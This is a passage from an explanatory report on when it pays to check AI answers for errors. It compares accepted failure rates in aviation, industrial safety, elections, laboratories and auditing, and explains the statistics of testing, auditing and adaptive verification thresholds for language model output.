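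The user sometimes only needs to know whether L is above or below a certain figure. If the check never changes a right answer to a wrong one, checking pays when L is greater than c/(pd). For an AI that is wrong 1% of the time and a $2 check that finds 80% of errors, checking pays when an error would cost more than $250. A user who can only estimate the cost of an error as somewhere between $2,000 and $20,000 therefore has enough information to decide to check, while an estimate of $5 to $50 is enough to decide against it. Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices for this reason, and find that the best choice often stays the same over a wide range.

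This works less well when most of the expected loss comes from rare, very costly errors. In the earlier example of dosing errors, where 1 in 100 cost $10,000 and the rest $1 each, a $1 check that catches every error saves money on average when the error rate is above 1%. If only 1 in 1,000 is that serious, the average loss per error is about $11 and the break-even rate is 9%. A user who has seen 50 errors, all of them trivial, has little basis for choosing between those two thresholds.

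## Written standards: the failure rates that sectors already accept

A user who cannot put a price on an error can still use a limit set in another field. Aviation authorities, safety engineers, election officials, medical laboratories and auditors all depend on systems that sometimes fail, and they have written down how much failure they accept. The limits range from about 1 failure in 10 to 1 in a billion, but they are stated in different units, and nearly all apply alongside other safeguards.

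### Aviation: one in a billion per flight hour

US rules for airliners require that any system failure that could kill several people be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) quantifies this in its current guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which sorts failures by severity and limits the average probability of each per flight hour.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
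|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be reliable, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Each limit applies to one type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Because the limits are stated with the word "about", a calculated probability of up to three times the limit can still pass in the two most severe classes.

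The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that system failures caused roughly 10% of them. They concluded that system failures should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Proving this for all hazards together was impractical, so they chose a convenient round number and assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 types of potentially catastrophic failure. Dividing the limit equally among them gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

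Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, a total of 75 million hours. One type of catastrophic failure exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of happening in that time. If all 100 types were at the limit, the fleet would average seven or eight such accidents. The FAA says the limits are not accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

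Manufacturers show compliance mainly by analysis, since testing a one-in-a-billion claim directly would take far too many flight hours. They work out which combinations of component failures would cause a disaster and calculate the probability of each. Whatever the calculated probability, designers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. They must also look for events that could disable a system and its backup together, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a design error common to both. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculation that puts it below one in a billion is not enough to show compliance.

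### Industrial safety systems

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems, such as the sensors, controller and valves that shut a pipeline when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level limits the chance that a safety function fails when needed, if it acts only occasionally, or its dangerous failures per hour, if it is in frequent or constant use. In the table, the ranges for occasional use come from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), and those for frequent or constant use come from a poster by the instrument maker PR electronics.

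| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Companies have to work out which level a hazard needs, because the standard doesn't specify it. Suppose pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in 10 years, and the company will tolerate one burst vessel in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which is SIL 2. If pressure rose dangerously every year, the same tolerance would require SIL 3. A failure rate that is acceptable for a system used occasionally can therefore be too high for one that people rely on every day.

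IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, sets the lowest target failure rate that can be claimed for a single system at 1 in 100,000 demands or one in a billion per hour. These limits match those in the table, and the draft describes them as the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present. The second edition, from 2010, remains in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

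In a worked example from the 61508 Association, the calculated failure rate of a shutdown system depends heavily on assumptions about testing and backups. The system has three pressure sensors, any two of which can trigger it; duplicate controllers; and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. If a yearly test finds every hidden fault, the system fails once in 777 demands. The rate rises to once in 295 if the backups share more failures and the tests find only 85% of hidden valve faults and 90% of hidden sensor faults.

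Most of the risk comes from the valves. With the association's formulas and failure rates, a single valve would fail on about 1 demand in 105, and two independent valves would both fail on about 1 in 8,200. But the example assumes that 10% of valve failures affect both valves, and even this modest share takes away most of the benefit of the backup, because the pair then fails on about 1 demand in 950.

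These calculations cover hardware that wears out or breaks at random. A programming mistake causes a failure whenever the same conditions arise, and the IEC draft says the probability of such "systematic" failures "cannot in general be quantified". Under the draft, a company can still claim the target rate if it has met all the standard's requirements for design, testing and management. The industrial equipment maker ABB lists three conditions for reaching a SIL, which concern the failure rate, the system's tolerance of hardware faults and the methods its designers used.

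### Ballots, blood tests and company accounts

A voting machine's task is closer to a language model's, because the machine has to interpret what a person put on a page. A federal statute, reproduced by FindLaw, requires machines used in federal elections to meet the error rate in a 2002 standard from the Federal Election Commission. The statute counts only errors by the machine, not by the voter. The 2002 standard sets a target of at most one error per 10 million ballot positions, which are the places where a voter can make a mark, and accepts up to one per 500,000 in testing. NIST's *Voting System Performance Guidelines* also define reading a vote in an empty position as an error.

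If each ballot has 100 positions, a county with 100,000 voters would average one error at the target rate and 20 at the testing limit. The commission chose the target so that machine errors would be very unlikely to change the result of even a close election.

The newest federal voting system guidelines replace the error rate with a test. Under *Requirements for VVSG 2.0* (2021), from the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a system must read at least 10 million ballot positions without an error. A manufacturer may test more positions, but the permitted number of errors stays at zero. The guidelines are voluntary except where state law requires them, according to the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025). The EAC was still reviewing a revision, version 2.1, in October 2026, according to *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions*,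 from the voting machine maker ES&S.

The same guidelines allow a scanner to jam, feed two ballots at once or reject a valid ballot up to once in 500 times. That is 20,000 times the target rate for misread positions. A poll worker notices a jam and feeds the ballot again, but would not notice a misread vote. The statute also requires a permanent paper record that officials can audit by hand and use in a recount, so an election does not depend entirely on the machine's accuracy.

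The US federal rules for medical laboratories, known as CLIA, limit the size of errors as well as their number. Laboratories are tested three times a year, usually on five samples whose values they don't know. A glucose result must be within 8% of the target (10% before January 2025) or within 6 milligrams per decilitre, whichever is greater. A potassium result must be within 0.3 millimoles per litre (previously 0.5). Regulators based the new limits partly on how much the substances vary naturally in the body and partly on what laboratories could achieve.

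For most tests, a laboratory passes if four of the five results are acceptable, but for blood groups all five must be right, because a transfusion of the wrong blood can kill. Five samples are too few to measure an error rate, so the 80% pass mark doesn't mean that regulators accept errors in 20% of patients' results. The exercise serves mainly to find laboratories with serious problems. Between exercises, laboratories generally run control samples with known values on each day they test patients, which lets them release most patients' results without repeating each test.

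Auditors set their limit as an amount of money, called tolerable misstatement, which is the largest error they will accept in an account without treating the financial statements as materially wrong. The PCAOB's sampling standard gives no fixed percentage. A common rule of thumb is that errors below 5% of profit are immaterial, but in 1999 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission accepted it only as a starting point. A smaller error can still matter if it turns a loss into a profit or hides an unlawful payment.

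If a company earns $100 million, 5% is $5 million, and the auditor might allow $3 million of error in unpaid customer invoices so that errors across several accounts do not add up to more than $5 million. The auditor checks a sample, estimates the total error in the account and compares it with the $3 million, leaving a margin in case the sample had unusually few errors. Because the limit applies to total dollars, one invoice that is wrong by $1 million matters more than a hundred wrong invoices of $10 each. A company that uses AI to process invoices could adopt this limit almost unchanged.

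### Rarer as the harm grows

In aviation, the acceptable probability of a failure falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity. This is close to the break-even formula, in which, if every check costs the same, a loss 100 times as large requires an error rate one-hundredth as high.

The FAA's scale implies plausible dollar losses for each level of failure. Suppose a crash kills 150 people and society values preventing each death at $13 million. The loss is about $2 billion, so at a limit of one crash per billion flight hours, the expected loss is $2 per hour. At the limit for hazardous failures, the same $2 implies a loss of $20 million, or one or two deaths. At the limit for major failures, it implies $200,000, which is reasonable for a frightening flight with some injuries. The British regulators did not derive their limits this way, but a scale based on constant expected loss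 would look much the same.

Severity explains only part of why accepted failure rates differ between sectors. A SIL 1 function may fail almost one time in 10, even when lives are at stake, because it acts only after something else has gone wrong and is often one of several protections. Most single misreads by a voting machine don't change the result, but the limit per ballot position is far stricter because the machine makes millions of readings and nobody sees most of its mistakes.

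An AI system that answers thousands of questions a day is closer to the voting machine. A company that copies a failure rate from another sector also has to consider how often the system will act, who will notice a mistake and what backup the system has. An assistant that suggests dosages to a pharmacist who calculates each one independently could acceptably have a much higher error rate than one that sends dosages directly to patients.

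### Rules that require a check

Some rules set no error rate and instead make a person responsible for checking. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. This duty is older than generative AI and makes no exception for accurate software.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' professional duties to AI. It is advisory, but state regulators consult such opinions when interpreting their own rules. Before submitting AI output to a court, lawyers must review it, including the citations and analysis, and correct errors. For other work, the amount of checking can depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read every contract if the lawyer has already tested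 the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This is a form of audit sampling, but the opinion sets no maximum error rate for the test.

Later court rules follow the stricter approach for material that enters a case. An Illinois Supreme Court policy, in effect since January 2025, permits AI but requires users to review its output thoroughly before submitting it. Under a 2025 California rule, courts that let judges and staff use generative AI must have a policy requiring reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors.

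Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or grade exams. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on it, override it and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to check each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows some exemptions for police and border control. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions, but the Act sets no number.

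The Act originally set Article 14 to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as 2 December 2027 and the second to as late as 2 August 2028. Whether the duty already applies to a particular system therefore depends on the amending legislation.

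### The case for a duty to check

A duty to check makes someone answerable for errors. Courts can fine a lawyer who cites an invented case, but they cannot fine a language model, and its developer may be far away and protected by contract. The client also knows to ask the lawyer for an explanation.

Such a duty can also correct bad incentives when the person who checks bears little of the loss from an error. Suppose checking a citation costs a lawyer $5, and filing a false one would cost that lawyer $100 in embarrassment. Without a penalty, the lawyer stops checking once the error rate falls below 5%. If courts impose a $5,000 fine for one in every five false citations, the lawyer's expected loss per false citation rises to $1,100, and checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below about 0.45%. The fine protects the opposing party and the court, whose losses the lawyer might otherwise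 ignore.

The best argument for a duty to check may be that users often don't know how frequently their AI tools are wrong. A small law firm rarely has an error rate for the kinds of questions it asks, and the developer's average may come from easier ones. A rule requiring lawyers to check every citation works without that number. It also still applies when a model changes, so lawyers know what to do without waiting for regulators to retest every product.

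### The case against it

A duty to check citations regardless of the model's accuracy becomes more wasteful as models improve. If each check costs $5 and each false citation costs $5,000, checking is clearly worthwhile when 1% of citations are false. But when only 0.01% are false, a firm that files 10,000 AI-generated citations a year spends $50,000 on checks to prevent $5,000 in losses. The firm might do more good by using that time to check whether the genuine cases support its argument.

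People may also check in name only. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Green also argues that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human in the process. The reviewer then takes the blame for errors that no one in that position could reliably have found. Green proposes that agencies show in advance that a system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

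That last requirement would improve many rules. A hospital that relies on human review could measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to some cases. If reviewers find only 30% of them, their approval offers little protection. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, errors would still reach patients in 0.7% of cases.

Fixed limits on error rates have weaknesses of their own. Developers can meet a limit by choosing easy test questions, and a system can meet it on average while working badly for one group of users. A company may treat the limit as permission to make that many mistakes, even when it could cheaply make fewer. A person injured by a system that met its limit may also find it harder to get compensation.

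The better approach depends on the task. If an outside tester can measure the error rate on the task itself, and someone keeps monitoring it, a limit on errors gives better protection for the money than a required signature. An AI that extracts dates from standard invoices is more likely to meet those conditions than one that gives legal advice on any subject. For citations in court filings, a duty to check still makes sense where the error rate is unknown, because finding a case in a database is quick and a false one can do a lot of harm. The ABA offers a useful compromise for contract summaries by letting lawyers test the AI first instead of checking every summary.

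### What does not transfer to language models

The numerical standards work best for devices that do the same job under known conditions. An engineer can count how often a type of valve sticks and expect similar valves in similar conditions to stick about as often next year. A language model's error rate, however, depends on what people ask it.

Suppose a model is wrong on 0.1% of routine questions and 10% of obscure ones. If 1% of questions are obscure, its overall error rate is about 0.2%. If 10% are obscure, the rate is about 1.1%. The same model could therefore meet a 0.5% limit in one office and exceed it in another, so anyone setting a limit for a language model has to specify which questions it covers.

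The FAA exempts failures of escape slides and emergency lighting from its probability limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the chance of each scenario. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It limits the effect of some brake failures by requiring that a single failure no more than double the braking distance. Equivalent rules for AI would restrict the questions a system may answer or cap the value of the payments it can approve.

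Most language model errors also resemble the systematic failures that IEC 61508 does not quantify. A model can repeat the same misunderstanding whenever a similar question comes up. Adding a second copy of the model doesn't help, and adding a different model helps only partly. When failures are rare, the assumption that 10% of valve faults affect both valves implies a correlation of about 0.1. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 for models from different families, so by this measure a second language model is a less independent backup than a second valve on the same pipe.

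When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA requires it to assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. A company that uses AI over the internet, however, may get a new version of the model before testing it on the company's own work. If the provider allows it, the company could follow the aviation rule by keeping the old version until the new one passes the same tests.

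The next edition of IEC 61508 will only partly cover AI. The draft divides AI software into three classes. It applies directly to class I, which existing safety methods can cover, and to class II only with extra requirements from another technical specification. For class III, where no known set of methods gives enough assurance, its safety integrity levels (SILs) can apply only to the hardware that runs the software. A large language model that answers open-ended questions would probably belong in class III. A SIL 3 rating for the computer running such a model would not measure whether the model's answers were true.

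Narrow tasks are more promising. Regulators have already accepted performance goals for some medical AI systems that act without a doctor and answer one question about one kind of image. A company can also give a general-purpose model a narrow job, such as copying totals from receipts, and set an error limit for that job alone. To monitor the model, the company can use a method from the laboratory rules. It can mix receipts with known totals into each day's work, and stop releasing results unchecked on any day the model gets too many of those receipts wrong.

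## Statistics: how much testing shows that an error rate is low enough

Suppose a company mixes 20 receipts with known totals into a day's work, and the model reads all 20 correctly. The company has learned little, because a model that misreads one receipt in ten would also read all 20 correctly about 12% of the time. If the company's limit is one error in 1,000, it needs thousands of such receipts to show that the model meets the limit, and until that is shown, having the limit doesn't justify ending the checks.

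### The rule of three

Suppose a tester puts n independent questions to a model and finds no errors. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%, since a clean run would be even less likely at any higher rate. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

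p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, finding no errors in 250 cases supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1.2%, and finding none in 1,000 cases supports the claim that it is below 0.3%.

By the same rule, showing that the error rate is below p takes about 3/p cases without an error. That is about 90 for the recipe conversion, where the break-even rate is 3.3%, and about 2,800 for court citations, where it is just over 0.1%. At $5 per check, testing the citations costs a law firm $14,000, but a firm that already checks every citation can get the evidence almost free by recording what it finds.

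A tester who follows this method will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. That protection disappears if people report only the tests that went well. If a developer tests 20 models whose true error rates are all exactly at the maximum acceptable rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

### When the test finds errors

A test with 4 errors in 500 cases gives an estimated error rate of 0.8%. The standard 95% interval runs from 0.2%, the rate at which 4 or more errors would have a 2.5% chance, to 2.0%, the rate at which 4 or fewer would have the same chance. The true rate could therefore be a quarter of the estimate or two and a half times the estimate. A user with a break-even rate of 1% cannot yet stop checking, even though the estimate is below 1%.

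Testers can allow for a few errors by planning a longer test. The table lists the number of cases required to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. The last column gives the chance that a model with a true error rate of 0.5% passes.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a model wrong 0.5% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
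| 4 | 913 | 52% |

The shortest test would reject this model almost four times out of five, even though its error rate is half the limit. A short test therefore saves work only if the model's error rate is far below the limit. Testers also have to choose the number of cases and the number of permitted errors in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding cases until the result looks good.

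### Rates too low to test

For aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli at NASA looked for a way to avoid such long tests and found none. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

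Removing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers fixed them, and assumed they would keep improving at the same pace. On that assumption, finding the last bug that kept a program above the target failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in tests. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. Language models partly fit this description, since a computer can ask a model more dosing questions in a week than a pharmacy would in decades. But someone also has to check each answer. To show that a model gets fewer than one dose in a million wrong, a pharmacist would have to grade 3 million answers, which at two minutes each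 is about 50 years of full-time work. Testing can establish much lower error rates when a program can do the grading, as it can for arithmetic or computer-checked proofs.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how likely a program is to keep working, as judged by an observer with no earlier opinion about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By the same reasoning, a user who has seen 1,000 correct answers and knows nothing else has about an even chance of seeing an error in the next 1,000.

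An observer can start with a more favourable opinion, but it has to rest on evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a typical time to failure of a million hours must have believed that figure almost from the start. A developer's good record adds little. If all of its previous n products met the standard, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five successes. Littlewood and Strigini also considered formal proofs, backup versions written by separate teams, and combinations of all these kinds of evidence, and concluded that no method then available could establish ultra-high reliability for complex software.

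According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest level, SIL 4, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough. Estimating a death rate close to the 2013 figure to within 20% would take the same 100 cars 8.8 billion miles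 and about 400 years, because the test would have to include about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale, and that regulators need other kinds of evidence and rules they can adapt as evidence comes in.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is close to that mileage. EVwire reports that the company's March 2026 safety update covers more than 220 million miles and that its fleet adds over 4 million a week. At that pace it would pass 275 million within 14 weeks, although a single death would raise the required mileage to about 435 million. Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers, so people were relying on the cars before the evidence was available.

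Less serious failures happen more often, so their rate can be measured sooner. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer crashes with injuries than its human benchmark, a difference that was statistically significant with a little over 5.4 million miles of driving. A hospital could measure how often an AI system gets doses wrong long before it could measure how often those errors kill. To draw conclusions about deaths, however, it would have to assume that the share of errors that are fatal stays about the same.

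### What breaks the calculation

All these formulas assume that the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Test questions for a language model tend to be clear and complete, while users leave out facts and make false assumptions. It is safest to draw test questions at random from what users actually asked. Testers also have to keep the questions that are hard to grade. If they discard 50 of 1,000 questions as too ambiguous and find no errors in the rest, the error rate for all 1,000 could still be as high as 5%.

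A model update weakens all earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same problem with bug fixes. A fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm that fault might do, so people can regain confidence only after the new version has run for a long time without failing. Strictly, a user's count of clean cases goes back to zero whenever the model changes. For tasks with short answers, a stored test set makes starting again much less work. If the new version gives the same answers as the old one to 2,900 of 3,000 questions already graded, people need to grade only its answers to the other 100. The user should keep the questions private, since a model that has trained on them will do better on them than on new ones.

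Graders make mistakes too. If d is the grader's catch rate and f is the share of right answers the grader marks wrong, the measured error rate is

pd + (1 − p)f.

If a grader finds only 70% of errors but never marks a right answer wrong, a test of 1,000 answers with none marked wrong supports an upper limit of 0.43% on the error rate, rather than 0.3%. False alarms distort low error rates much more than missed errors do. If the grader marks 1% of right answers wrong (f = 1%), even a perfect model would appear to be wrong 1% of the time. Subtracting the false alarms works only if the tester knows f very precisely, because an uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points is three times as large as a 0.1% limit. It is usually easier to have an expert recheck every answer marked wrong, since there are few of them.

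Details that have nothing to do with correctness can change an AI grader's verdict. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the order of the responses, the names of variables and misleading comments changed AI verdicts on computer code. It also cites a study in which apologetic or wordy phrasing changed verdicts on whether a response was safe.

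A test gives less evidence when errors cluster in the same reports. Suppose a tester grades 1,000 claims, 50 from each of 20 reports, and finds no errors. If the correlation between errors in the same report is 0.1, the usual survey-sampling formula shows that those claims provide only as much evidence as about 170 independent ones. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 1.8%, six times the figure for 1,000 independent claims. Taking one claim from each of 1,000 reports would avoid this problem, though the tester would have to open many more documents.

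A model with a low average error rate can still do badly on one group of questions. If a hospital tests a model on 1,000 dosing questions, only 30 of which concern newborns, and finds no errors, the result supports an error rate below 0.3% overall but only below 9.5% for newborns. To show that the error rate is below 1% in each of ten groups, the hospital would need 299 error-free answers per group, or nearly 3,000 in all.

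Waymo's crash record shows how much results can differ between groups. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, puts the company's overall crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher. Waymo had driven relatively little in Austin, so the result there may be due to chance, but the overall rate can't show whether it is.

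### Designing an audit

Someone who has stopped checking every answer can still audit a random sample. The error rate that an audit can rule out depends on the number of answers in the sample, and very little on the percentage audited unless the sample includes a large part of the total. If a firm audits 5% of 60,000 invoices and finds no errors in the 3,000 it checks, the result supports an error rate below 0.1%. If the firm has only 1,200 invoices, a 5% audit covers 60 of them, and the same clean result supports only a rate below 5%.

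Audits also have to detect changes in the error rate. Suppose a company audits 100 answers a week and its model is normally wrong 0.5% of the time. If it investigates whenever it finds three or more errors in a week, it will have a false alarm about once every 70 weeks. If an update raises the error rate to 2%, the company will take about three weeks on average to detect the change. If it sends out 10,000 answers a week, it will have released roughly 460 extra errors by then. Auditing more answers for the first few days after an update would shorten the delay.

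A cheap AI grader can help experts estimate an error rate with fewer checks, if they also check some of the answers it passes. Suppose the grader marks 300 of 10,000 answers as wrong. Experts check 100 of those and find 40 real errors, then check 500 of the 9,700 answers that passed and find one. The estimate is 40% of 300 plus 0.2% of 9,700, or about 139 errors, an error rate of 1.4%. Dividing the 41 errors found by the 600 answers checked would give 6.8%, which is too high because the experts checked a much larger share of the flagged answers than of the passed ones.

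Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 9,700 answers that passed. Finding one error in 500 of them is compatible with a total of anywhere from 1 to about 108 errors. Experts who checked only the suspicious answers would never find these errors, a problem that statisticians studying medical tests call verification bias.

Ham and colleagues work out how to divide such an audit between people and AI at the lowest cost. Their method, SCALE, tests which of two possible error rates, such as 10% and 20%, applies to a whole population of answers. For each answer, it can use a person, an AI grader, or an AI grader followed by a person if the AI's verdict leaves enough doubt. It keeps a running total of the evidence for one rate over the other and stops once the total crosses a limit in either direction. If the answers run out first, it uses a test fixed in advance.

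In the simulations, the AI grader was right 80% of the time. Collecting an answer cost 1 unit, AI grading cost 1, and human grading, which was always right, cost 10. The human-only audit in the table could also stop early, and it cost less than using only the AI grader.

| Allowed chance of choosing the wrong rate | Cost with people only | Cost with SCALE | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,102 | 714 | 35% |
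| 1% | 1,718 | 1,093 | 36% |
| 0.01% | 3,421 | 2,081 | 39% |

The percentages in the first column are limits on the audit's chance of reaching the wrong conclusion, not error rates for the answers. At the strictest setting, the audit has at most a 0.01% chance of mistaking a population of answers with 10% errors for one with 20%, or the reverse.

The saving depends on the price of human grading. With the allowed chance at 1%, SCALE saved 20% when human grading cost 5 units and 21% when it cost 20. It saved nothing at 2 units, where using only people was just as cheap, or at 50 units, where using only AI was just as cheap. These simulations assume that the auditor knows how often the AI grader is wrong. Otherwise the auditor first needs a pilot sample that both people and the AI have graded.

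Much of the benefit would disappear at the error rates most users care about. A grader that is right 80% of the time marks 26% of answers wrong when the true error rate is 10%, and 32% when it is 20%. An auditor can detect that difference with a relatively small sample. If the true error rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the grader marks 20.06% and 20.12% of answers wrong, and the auditor would need an enormous sample to tell them apart. A much more accurate grader could still help.

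### Thresholds that move during use

An audit estimates the error rate after the fact. Kiyani and colleagues call the online version of their policy Selective Strong Verification. While the system is running, it tries to hold two kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, at levels the user chooses. It still combines a cheap check with a strong one, but because it moves the two thresholds as results come in, the cheap check's scores don't have to be calibrated. The system handles each answer as follows:

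1. The cheap check gives the answer a score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system accepts the answer, except that it sends a small random share of such answers to the strong check. If the score is below the lower threshold, it rejects the answer, with the same exception. Answers in between always go to the strong check.
3. If the strong check finds that an answer is wrong, the system raises the upper threshold if the answer had scored above it, and otherwise lowers the threshold slightly.
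4. If the strong check finds that an answer is right, the system lowers the lower threshold if the answer had scored below it, and otherwise raises the threshold slightly.

Suppose the user wants the system to accept no more than 5% of wrong answers, the step size is 0.01, and the system sends 10% of high-scoring answers to the strong check. Each wrong answer found above the upper threshold raises that threshold by 0.01 × 0.95/0.1, or 0.095. Each wrong answer found between the thresholds lowers it by 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. Dividing by 0.1 compensates for the 90% of high-scoring answers that skip the strong check. The increases and decreases balance when 5% of wrong answers score above the upper threshold.

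The random checks are essential because, without them, a system that had become too lenient would accept nearly everything unchecked and its mistakes would go undetected.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the share of wrong answers that are accepted stays below its target plus a margin. The same holds for the share of right answers that are rejected. The proof requires no assumptions about the questions, the model or the quality of the quick check. But the margin shrinks slowly. With the settings above and 95% confidence, it is 43 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and about 3 points after 100,000. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would have to answer 10 million questions to make 100,000 errors. The method did much better in practice than the proof guarantees. With targets of 15%, both shares settled near 15% on three difficulty levels of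 the MATH benchmark and on Sudoku.

Stricter targets require more checks. In the Sudoku experiment, the strong check examined the digits the model proposed, and one wrong digit could ruin a puzzle.

| Target for both kinds of error | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| No strong checks | 33.6% | 0 |
| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
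| 0.1% | 43.1% | 3.31 |
| Every step checked | 44.2% | 5.32 |

Lowering the target from 10% to 5% increased the number of puzzles solved by 3 in every 100, while lowering it from 1% to 0.1% added checks without increasing the number solved. On the hardest mathematics problems, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of strong checks, so there was no similarly obvious point to stop adding them.

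A user relying on accepted answers needs to know what share of them are wrong. Limiting the percentage of wrong answers that get accepted does not limit that share. The table applies the same 5% target to two sets of questions, and its other figures are assumed.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Total answers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 5,000 |
| Wrong answers accepted unchecked | 10 | 250 |
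| All answers accepted unchecked | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 0.125% | 25% |

The system meets its target in both cases, but only the easy questions come close to an error rate that a lawyer or a pharmacist could accept. To keep the share of accepted answers that are wrong from exceeding a limit p*, the target can be at most p* times the share of answers accepted, divided by the model's error rate. If the limit is 0.5%, the model is wrong 5% of the time and the system accepts 60% of answers, the target can be as high as 6%. If the model's error rate rises to 20% and the other figures stay the same, the target has to fall to 1.5%. The random checks of high-scoring answers show whether the error rate among accepted answers stays within the limit, because they sample the answers the system would otherwise accept.

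The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so a system with a 5% target could accept 1% of the wrong answers about cooking and 20% of the wrong answers about medicine. Kiyani and colleagues suggest letting the thresholds depend on the question, but leave that to future work.

### Deleting doubtful claims

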